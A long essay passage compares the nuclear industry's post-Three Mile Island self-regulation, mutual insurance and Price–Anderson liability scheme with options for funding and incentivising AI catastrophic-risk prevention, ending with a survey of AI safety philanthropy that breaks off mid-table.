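The idea for the safety body came partly from the industry. According to a speaker in a National Academies volume, a follow-up committee under Byron Lee, of the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, recommended an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In October 1979 Kemeny's commission also urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and called for accredited training of plant operators. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* notes that INPO was set up within nine months of the accident.

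The operators had motives beyond fear of another meltdown. Kemeny recalled that his commission's twelve members ranged from strong supporters to strong opponents of nuclear power, so the industry could not count on a friendly report. INPO's leaders briefed the NRC's commissioners on its founding, staffing and plans while it was still a new organisation, according to an NRC transcript.

INPO's members elect its board every year. An account of its organisation in the NRC's records lists twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities on the board. Because these people all run companies that INPO inspects, an advisory council of nine to fifteen people, mainly from outside the nuclear industry, reviews INPO's work (the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*), but it can only advise.

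INPO evaluates each plant on site and the head-office departments that support it. It accredits training programmes, studies accidents and near misses, and passes the lessons to its other members. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. After an inspection, INPO gives the operator a report card and recommendations.

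INPO has no legal power to fine an operator or close a plant. It relies mostly on pressure from other operators, whose chief executives have good reason to care about a bad report on another company's plant. It can also turn to the regulator, the NRC. In one case that Trout takes from Rees, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

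The NRC can revoke a licence. It also places every reactor in one of five performance categories, the worst of which requires a shutdown. A chief executive may be able to ignore disapproving colleagues, but not a regulator that can stop the plant from earning money.

### Why an operator can't easily leave

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an operator might be unable to pay to clean up its plant. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each reactor site. Only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), currently sells this insurance, and it insures only INPO members. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose its NEIL policy and find it very hard to meet the NRC's requirement.

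The industry chose to link insurance to membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The link is effective in large part because a federal rule requires operators to carry the insurance. This largely prevents free riding, because an operator that tried it would risk its right to run a plant.

NEIL is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If one member has an expensive accident, the other members bear the loss, so they want NEIL to notice carelessly run plants. INPO's inspections now influence whether NEIL will insure a plant and at what price.

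Suppose 50 equal operators own a mutual, and one runs its plant so badly that it adds $5 million a year to the mutual's expected claims. If they all pay the same premium, each pays $100,000 a year for that operator's carelessness. Sending in inspectors for $1 million a year, or $20,000 per operator, would save them money if it solved the problem. They could also charge the careless operator a higher premium, which would give it a reason to improve even if it didn't care about the others.

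A separate pool of ordinary insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), covers harm to the public. Its nuclear engineers inspect plants, and it can add a surcharge based on what they find. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025. Even a surcharge that doubled this would be a small expense for a nuclear plant, so an executive may care more about the bad inspection report than the money.

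### The bill for a large accident

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Act makes plant owners responsible for all damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, it caps their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at one large reactor.

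| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The private insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above this | Congress decides | No amount set |

Total coverage is about $16.3 billion. Owners pay the second layer only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. The annual limit protects owners from a sudden bill but could make victims wait for compensation.

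The second layer gives every owner a financial stake in the safety of every other plant. If an accident at one reactor did $10 billion of damage to the public, the first layer would pay $500 million and the owners would share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It therefore has much more reason than a small company to pay for inspections, as Olson's theory of small groups would predict.

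A drawback of equal shares is that the company that caused the accident would also pay only $100 million for that reactor, about 1 per cent of the damage to the public. It would lose the reactor too, which is a strong reason for care. But the charge does more to make owners watch each other than to make a careless owner change its ways, so the other owners need an organisation through which they can act.

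The limit on the total weakens the incentive further. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that Fukushima, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Better emergency equipment that reduced the damage from $90 billion to $50 billion would spare the public $40 billion but save the owners nothing under the Act. Preventing the accident would still save them $47.8 billion. So the limit discourages spending to make a huge accident less harmful more than it discourages spending to make one less likely.

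Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners would otherwise have to insure against more of the damage or risk bankruptcy. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of compensation and probably receive the money sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Removing the limit would not enable one operator to pay $90 billion. Bankruptcy already limits what any company can lose, and the second layer collects far more money than most operators could pay alone.

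Small reactors can be exempt from the shared charge, even though their owners share the industry's reputation. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, the plant would need only first-layer insurance, of $74 million at most under the rules in force in early 2025. The federal government would pay for further damage, up to a total of $560 million.

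### Why sharing the bill had not been enough

Congress added the shared charge in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, but the operators did not build an effective safety body in that time. Trout argues that they did so only after they had experienced a major accident and begun paying premiums in advance.

The shared charge was easy to ignore. It fell due only after an accident worse than any the industry had experienced, and no accident has triggered it since. It was also the same for every reactor, so a careful operator got no discount. Earlier federal fees had a similar weakness. The government once promised to cover damage above the private insurance in return for a fee based on a plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that operators could reduce this fee only by building a smaller plant.

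A yearly premium that depends on inspections is much harder to overlook than a charge after an accident, even if the expected loss is the same. In the hypothetical mutual, each operator pays $100,000 every year for one member's carelessness. If operators were charged only after an accident, each would face the same expected cost but might receive no bill for decades. A manager who expects to retire before then could reasonably leave the problem to a successor.

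Payment in advance cannot be the whole explanation, because operators were already paying premiums to ANI when the accident happened. Trout thinks it mattered who owned the insurer. The insurance companies in the pool bear ANI's losses, while the operators themselves bear NEIL's, and operators know better than outsiders which plants are badly run. This explanation is plausible, and Trout cites several other industries in which mutuals were good at preventing losses.

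The accident frightened the operators, brought new federal rules and led to new insurance within a short period, so one industry's history cannot show which of these did most to make them cooperate. INPO already existed when the operators linked it to NEIL's policies, so the insurance premiums cannot explain why they founded it. The accident explains that better, though the premiums may explain why members kept cooperating after their fear faded. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, also has a professional interest in the lesson.

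NEIL's compulsory policy pays to stabilise and clean up the operator's own site, while the Price–Anderson layers pay for harm to everyone else. Inspections that prevent meltdowns reduce both losses, but evacuation plans protect the neighbours without saving the reactor, so a mutual that insures only its members' property has less reason to care about them.

### Are the plants safer?

No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. How much this proves depends on how dangerous the plants were before then. A 1981 study that Trout cites used insurance premiums to work out how much risk insurers saw. They seemed to expect serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992 an analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

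The country's reactors have accumulated roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the accident. At the insurers' rate, about eleven of them should have suffered core damage by now. Even if the insurers had exaggerated the risk several times over, the absence of meltdowns would be surprising unless the plants had become safer. But we cannot tell from this record how safe they are today. If the true rate were one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of seeing none in 4,500.

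Federal ratings are also good. For 2025 the NRC placed five of the 95 reactors in its second-best category, which means extra inspections, and none in the three worst (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). ANI's inspection ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with INPO's own safety index. This agreement suggests that the inspectors are measuring something real, though they could all be overlooking the same danger.

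It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare with. After the accident the industry also changed its operator training, emergency planning and control-room design, and crews gained decades of experience. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the gains of the previous twenty years to the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in federal rules that focused attention on the largest risks, but does not claim a separate effect for INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who speaks for INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff.

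Routine safety figures can also be misleading. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the official inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster, reports that the oil company BP announced a fall of about 75 per cent in injuries and spills since 1999. In the same period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. BP had concentrated on accidents to individual workers and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. A fall in a nuclear operator's injury rate would likewise be weak evidence that a meltdown had become less likely.

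### Rees's praise and the case against secrecy

Rees judged INPO an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself. In his account, which Trout largely accepts, the operators spent years building an inspector they trusted and changing how managers and control-room staff thought about their work, and as a result the worst plants improved a great deal and the best ones improved too. INPO's leaders made a similar case to the oil spill commission in August 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

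One objection to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is that the public cannot check its work, because it usually keeps its safety index private. Secrecy can encourage candor, since a plant manager may admit a mistake to engineers from other utilities but hide it if newspapers would report it. But people who live near a badly rated plant may never learn what other utilities know about it.

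The operators' dependence on each other can encourage concealment. After Three Mile Island the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose embarrassing facts about how both companies worked. Trout reports that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to stop the publicity. The other operators wanted safer plants, but they also wanted the public to hear less about unsafe ones, and avoiding publicity cost less than improving safety.

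INPO's independence is also open to question. The executives on its board answer to the companies it inspects, and they may be reluctant to approve standards that would be expensive for all of those companies. INPO also wrote the section on the industry's safety work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the government prepared for other countries to review. Readers abroad therefore get the industry's description of itself, though having INPO write it may be sensible because INPO knows the work best.

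The oil spill commission recommended stronger self-policing for oil companies only as a supplement to government oversight. Rees reached a similar view of nuclear power in later work with Neil Gunningham. As Trout summarises it, operators keep disciplining each other partly because they expect tougher regulation if they stop.

That expectation may now be weaker. The NRC plans to cut its security inspection procedures from eleven to six and to inspect emergency preparedness every two years, with inspectors visiting in person only for the exercises. These changes may remove work that did little for safety, and the insurance rules still tie operators to INPO. But if Gunningham and Rees are right, INPO will find it harder to discipline a failing plant when the NRC is less likely to step in.

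## What the expected losses from AI would justify spending

Any estimate of what preventing an AI catastrophe is worth has to start from assumptions about how likely one is and what the money would achieve, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that some experts fear. Insurers judging a nuclear plant, by contrast, can rely partly on decades of reactor records.

The Stanford economist Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. If AI is at least as likely to kill people, Jones argues, spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile. He admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

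US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that price, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that sum would still be more than 5 per cent of GDP a year.

Jones's model assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone about ten years from now, and that spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained, and so on. The model counts only the lives of people alive today. Optimal spending is the share of GDP at which another dollar of prevention is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

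| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 per cent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2 per cent along with the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in nearly all the others. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

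The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this roughly by multiplying three numbers: what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and the number of years of spending. Spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. In the baseline, the numbers are 0.6 years' income, a half and ten, which gives 3. The result falls below 1 if the risk is only 0.1 per cent (0.3) or if spending is a fifth as effective (0.6).

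### A problem with the sums

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years adds up to nearly 1.6 years' income per person and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones values a life at about 180 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about 0.6 years of consumption.

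Jones's model seems to measure the value of a life in single years but counts ten years of spending as one. If it counted all ten, it would take a risk of 10 per cent to justify spending 15.8 per cent of GDP. With his other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend would be zero for any risk below about 2.4 per cent, including his baseline risk.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the assumption about effectiveness is a guess. A simpler calculation shows how much depends on it. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,600. It is worth paying if

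p × f × $10 million > $8,600

where p is the probability that AI kills everyone and f is the share of that risk the spending removes.

| Probability (p) | Share the spending must remove (f) | Value per person if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | $1,000 |
| 1% | 8.6% | $10,000 |
| 5% | 1.7% | $50,000 |
| 10% | 0.9% | $100,000 |

Jones also allows for people being older when the risk arrives and caring less about the future than the present. Doing the same here would raise the required shares by about half. His baseline implies that this much spending would remove only about 3 per cent of the risk. That is enough if the probability is 5 per cent but far too little if it is 1 per cent.

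None of this requires much concern for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. Arguments based on the vast number of possible future people would go further and imply that the present generation must make extreme sacrifices, so a democratic government could not use them to guide policy.

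### Numbers that nobody can check

Many experts put the risk well above 1 per cent. In a 2023 survey that Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the average was above 10 per cent. Trout reports two higher estimates. In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation.

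These estimates do not all describe the same event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. It defines an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. That includes a permanent dictatorship, which most people might survive. Using a survey estimate of existential risk in a calculation based on deaths may therefore overstate the number of lives at stake.

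A more basic objection is that the numbers are too speculative to use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes AI risk as Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can determine the probabilities. An insurer can count past house fires, but Hinton has no record of earlier AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate. The people who choose to study AI may also be unusually impressed by its power. And if a guess of 1 per cent can justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars, people worried about other speculative dangers can claim the same money on the same grounds.

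In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns that policies built on contested forecasts tend to lead to deadlock or overconfidence. He describes an alternative, which is to test policies against hundreds of plausible futures and keep what works reasonably well in most.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 15.8 per cent, but a weaker reason to spend nothing, because that choice also depends on a guess about the risk. Someone who thinks that spending 1 per cent of GDP would cut the risk by a tenth, and still opposes it, must put the risk below about 0.9 per cent or value lives at less than the government does. The evidence on the effectiveness of spending may be even weaker. Surveys give researchers' estimates of how likely a disaster is, but Jones had no comparable evidence on how much a given sum would reduce that likelihood.

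### Why a developer may refuse

Safety spending can be worthwhile for society without being worthwhile for the company that pays for it. Suppose an AI accident would cause $2 trillion of damage, and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) could make it one percentage point less likely with a $5 billion safety programme. On average, the programme would save society $20 billion in damage.

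The developer is worth $200 billion. The accident would bankrupt it, but it can't lose more than it has, so its expected saving in the payment test from the first section is only $2 billion, and it refuses to pay. Limited liability protects whatever its shareholders own outside the company, so they have little reason to worry about the other $1.8 trillion in losses.

Trout considers a smaller bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using 2025 figures, he concludes that the largest technology companies could pay it but several start-ups probably could not. He therefore thinks bankruptcy is a less important problem than competition. That is plausible at $20 billion, but a $2 trillion bill would exceed the net assets of even the largest companies he considers.

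Competition makes the developer's decision worse. Suppose dominating the market is worth $400 billion, and the programme also delays the developer's next model, lowering its chance of dominance by five percentage points. The delay adds an expected cost of $20 billion. Even a company that could pay for all $2 trillion of damage would now refuse, because the $5 billion programme would cost it $25 billion in total and save it only $20 billion. Society doesn't lose the extra $20 billion if an equally careful rival takes the lead. If every developer had to adopt the same programme, none would fall behind, and the fully liable company would spend the $5 billion.

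Jones told Gilson that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Each company reasons that the others will keep racing even if it stops, and that it may be safer than they are, so racing looks responsible as well as profitable.

Some safety work pays for itself, such as making a chatbot invent fewer facts, which attracts customers. But customers cannot easily see that a company has made a rare catastrophe less likely, and rivals can copy much of the research. Trout thinks developers therefore neglect catastrophic risks in particular. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, although researchers may naturally favour more research.

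Good intentions would not be enough either. Suppose ten developers care only about the public, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one releases such a system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues, whom Trout cites, call this the unilateralist's curse. The fastest developer may also be the one that most underestimates the danger.

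### Refuges and doubts

The people who run or finance a developer also have their own lives and wealth to protect. Suppose a rich investor would lose the equivalent of $1 billion in a disaster. A programme that reduces the chance of the disaster by one percentage point is worth $10 million to this investor, who should agree to contribute $4 million towards it. If the investor owns a remote estate and believes that sheltering there would prevent 70 per cent of the loss, the programme is worth only $3 million, and the investor refuses.

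How well the estate would work depends on the disaster. Stored food and a private generator could help during a long power cut, and isolation might protect a family from an engineered epidemic. These measures would do much less against a permanent loss of human control, and the investor's shares could become worthless in any of these cases. But the decision to pay depends on how well the investor believes the estate would work, just as it depended on belief for Hamburg's merchants when they trusted their water.

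Doubt about whether spending works can have the same effect. Suppose five developers, each worth $200 billion, could share the $5 billion programme, which works only if all of them join. Trout argues that one serious accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. If such an accident would destroy all five companies, each developer pays $1 billion for the programme and gains $2 billion from it. But if each thinks that every rival has only an 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all four do is about 41 per cent. The expected gain then falls to $0.8 billion, which is less than the $1 billion payment, so nobody pays.

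Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate agreements, in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players did not know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. The groups were small and the sums modest, but AI developers face a similar problem because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and cannot be sure how rivals will respond.

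### An owner of the whole economy

A pension fund that owns 1 per cent of every company has different interests from the founder of an AI company. If one AI developer loses its lead to another, the fund's gain on one holding roughly offsets its loss on the other. The fund also owns part of the banks, factories and power companies that an accident would damage.

If companies bore all $2 trillion of the damage, the programme would save this fund $200 million on average and cost it $50 million through its stake in the developer, so the fund should want the programme. An early investor with 10 per cent of the developer and nothing else would also gain $200 million, but would lose $2.5 billion from the cost of the programme and the delay, and could reasonably oppose it.

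Much of the damage would fall on people rather than companies, which weakens the fund's motive for caution. The fund would still gain from caution if companies bore 40 per cent of the damage, but not if they bore less than a quarter. Slower AI development could also reduce profits elsewhere, and in this example the fund would prefer speed if that loss exceeded $15 billion across all companies. Diversification therefore makes an owner weigh the effects on the whole economy, which may or may not favour caution.

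A fund that prefers caution may have little power to insist on it. Founders or early backers can hold most of the votes, and some developers sell no shares to the public. Influencing a company also costs money, and other funds could benefit without contributing.

### What a government stands to lose

A government can count damage to people as well as to companies, and it can make every developer within its borders follow the same rule. If it paid for the $5 billion programme alone, its country would gain if it faced more than a quarter of the damage. A country facing 40 per cent would avoid $8 billion in damage, while one facing 5 per cent would avoid only $1 billion and would rather another country paid.

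The ozone treaty gave the United States a similar reason to act alone, but it is harder for a careful country to protect itself from AI developed elsewhere. If a less cautious foreign company takes the lead, it may bring back part of the danger. Losing half the reduction in danger this way would lower the first country's saving from $8 billion to $4 billion, and it should then not act alone. A government may also fear a rival's military advantage more than an accident.

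An agreement binding both countries would restore the full saving. Jones suggested to Gilson that international institutions could control advanced AI somewhat as they have controlled nuclear weapons, though he worried that far more people might have access to AI than to nuclear weapons.

### Sending developers the bill

Liability law is meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause, which should give them a reason to prevent it. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was less careful than the law requires, and courts often compare its care with common practice in its industry. Companies in an industry with low standards can therefore avoid much of the cost. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was as careful as its rivals.

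Even under strict liability, a court cannot collect more than the company has. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge companies for some of the harm they could not pay for after a larger one. Suppose an AI system does $50 million of damage through a failure that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected loss from the larger disaster.

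In his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout objects that courts would struggle to estimate such chances and that the penalty might be unconstitutional. He also thinks companies might see lawyers as a safer investment than accident prevention. The proposal depends on smaller accidents being a reliable sign of larger ones, but the most dangerous failures may come without warning.

### What insurers will cover

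Compulsory insurance would turn some of the expected loss into a yearly bill, but insurers currently avoid most of the largest risks. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout on each claim. In late 2025 the insurance data company Verisk was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

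Insurers are more willing to cover ordinary mistakes than catastrophes. Tran describes large insurers trying out policies for losses from chatbots that state false information. Such losses are fairly easy to measure, and insurers can learn from frequent small claims, but they cannot wait for several catastrophes before setting a price for them.

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would do little good. If it required only about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm, insurers would spend little effort on catastrophes. The largest companies could also use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and have little reason to contradict it.

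Trout prefers to require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and to bar them from using captives, which are insurers they own themselves. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured, but that cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If they didn't, the government could compel insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

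A $2 billion policy would cover only a thousandth of the hypothetical $2 trillion disaster. Making that disaster one percentage point less likely would save the insurer $20 million on average, so the saving from a lower premium could never repay a developer for a $5 billion safety programme. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more. If the law forbids a developer to operate without insurance, the insurer can demand safety measures that cost far more than the premium.

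A mutual could also fund safety research that no single developer would pay for. The nuclear industry gives some reason to expect members to inspect each other well, but AI developers compete more directly than American electricity companies did. Members would have to share sensitive information with rivals, and one disaster could bankrupt several of them at once. A mutual would be more useful for inspections than for compensating victims.

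Trout acknowledges a criticism from the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers may be unable to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Cyber insurers often set prices by a customer's size and industry rather than by how careful it is. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with extra login checks. That works when insurers know what helps, but this is much less clear for an AI system more capable than any before it.

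### The expectation of a rescue

Charity hazard is the tendency of people and companies to take less care because they expect a public rescue. A government may say that it will not save a failed company or compensate the victims of a disaster, but few people will believe it if the company is important to the economy or there are many victims. If the $200 billion developer expects a rescue to preserve half its value, its expected saving from the safety programme falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

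A government might rescue a company indirectly, by paying for the emergency response or helping the industry recover with generous contracts. Trout points out that the public might instead demand harsh regulation after an AI disaster, which would make a rescue less likely. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for example, public charity towards the companies responsible seems to have been fairly limited, although they did rely on the government's emergency services.

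Trout's 2024 paper proposes that governments charge developers for this protection before they train a model above a certain size. The fee would depend on experts' estimates of the risk. If it equalled the expected damage, a programme that made the $2 trillion accident one percentage point less likely would lower the fee by $20 billion, giving the developer the same reason to pay for the programme as society has. But if the accident's initial probability were 3 per cent, the fee would be $60 billion, which might stop most developers from training the model.

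The government would set the fee by surveying independent experts and the developers. A scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. A developer's answer would not count towards its own fee. The method cannot give experts knowledge they lack, so the objection that nobody can determine these probabilities still applies.

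The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many contributors. In the standard version of this scheme, four contributions of $1 million bring a project's total to $16 million, while a single contribution of $4 million gets no government money. This rewards research that several companies find useful, but it also gives them a reason to collude or to split one donation among several names.

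### Harm that no court can repair

AI companies can cause harm in countries whose courts have little power over them. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead, but it raised difficult questions about which country's law applied. If a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model, a patient harmed by the chatbot may have a fairly clear claim against the local firm but a very uncertain one against the American company.

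The European Union made it easier to claim compensation for defective products but never adopted a proposed directive on AI liability. Tran considers international compensation funds, like those for nuclear accidents, but doubts that rival governments will agree on one. She also asks why taxpayers should support a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines. If courts can hold a developer liable for only 40 per cent of the harm it causes, the developer would have only 40 per cent of the proper incentive to prevent harm, even under strict liability and with unlimited wealth.

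No liability rule can work after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay. Trout accepts that a government could not pay such a claim either. A fee for this risk would really be a tax on a dangerous activity. Insurance against smaller disasters may still help prevent extinction if those disasters have the same causes, but a measure that only speeds up compensation would not.

Some charges would not require estimating each developer's risk. Mengesha suggests that companies publish what they will do if particular warning signs appear, and put up a bond that they lose if they fail to act. The bond would give a company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise very little. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. This tax would be simpler to collect than a risk-based fee, but a careful company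 would pay as much per chip as a careless one.

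## Who has paid for AI safety so far

Jones proposes a tax on AI chips that would make the companies that buy them pay for safety research. So far, most of the money that outsiders can trace has come from gifts, many of them from one married couple. The elite in this case consists of a few dozen very rich donors, the people who run the frontier developers, and the governments that could make those developers pay.

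### A short list of givers

These figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders kept by the grants platform Manifund and updated to 1 November. Many of them are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
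| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| Six smaller funders | about $32m | about $93m |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because several of these funders give to each other. They also include some money for work on other dangers. For example, about 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

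Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has been looking for more donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million of that year's total of over $1 billion across all its causes. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the other $34 million.

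Fear of personal loss is a poor explanation for gifts this large. A donor with $15 billion who gives away $1 billion would have to cut the chance of losing everything by nearly seven percentage points to come out ahead financially, and no one can promise that $1 billion will do that. These donors may well fear for their families, but so do many billionaires who give nothing, and a sense of duty probably explains more of the difference.

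The donors do worry about each other's contributions. When Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for pooling grants, announced its first round in July 2026, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders put in $10 million too. This conditional pledge, the kind described in the first section, seems to have worked, since by November the organisers expected to grant about $45 million. A handful of donors who know one another can make a threat to withhold money believable more easily than rival companies can.

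### Commitments and spending

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's higher figure for 2025 comes from public grant lists that define the field differently. Recipients may take years to spend committed money on salaries and computing time. For example, Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, will receive $68 million over three.

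If half of every grant were paid in the year it was committed and half in the next, grantees would have received about $675 million in 2026 from commitments made in 2025 and 2026. When giving rises this fast, annual commitment totals overstate how much money the field has.

Some promised money never arrives. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialised and the fund's website no longer mentions it. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material it has since taken down. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, but spread over three to seven years, which could mean as little as €7 million a year.

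AI safety funders are short of staff as well as money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its grantmakers, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, and that a new recruit would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have reason to make the job sound important, but the claim fits the pace of recent decisions. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

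Much of the expected wealth belongs to people who own shares in AI companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though they did not promise it to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets for all causes. It then reduces that figure to account for how much donors can sell, how much they will pay out each year and how much of that will go to safety. Nobody has good evidence for the share that will go to safety.

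### The OpenAI Foundation's first billion

The largest potential giver is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, and had given about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

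That is one dollar in four thousand, but it would be unfair to make much of this ratio, because the foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and took its present form only in October. Its announcements since then are a fairer basis for comparison.

| | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
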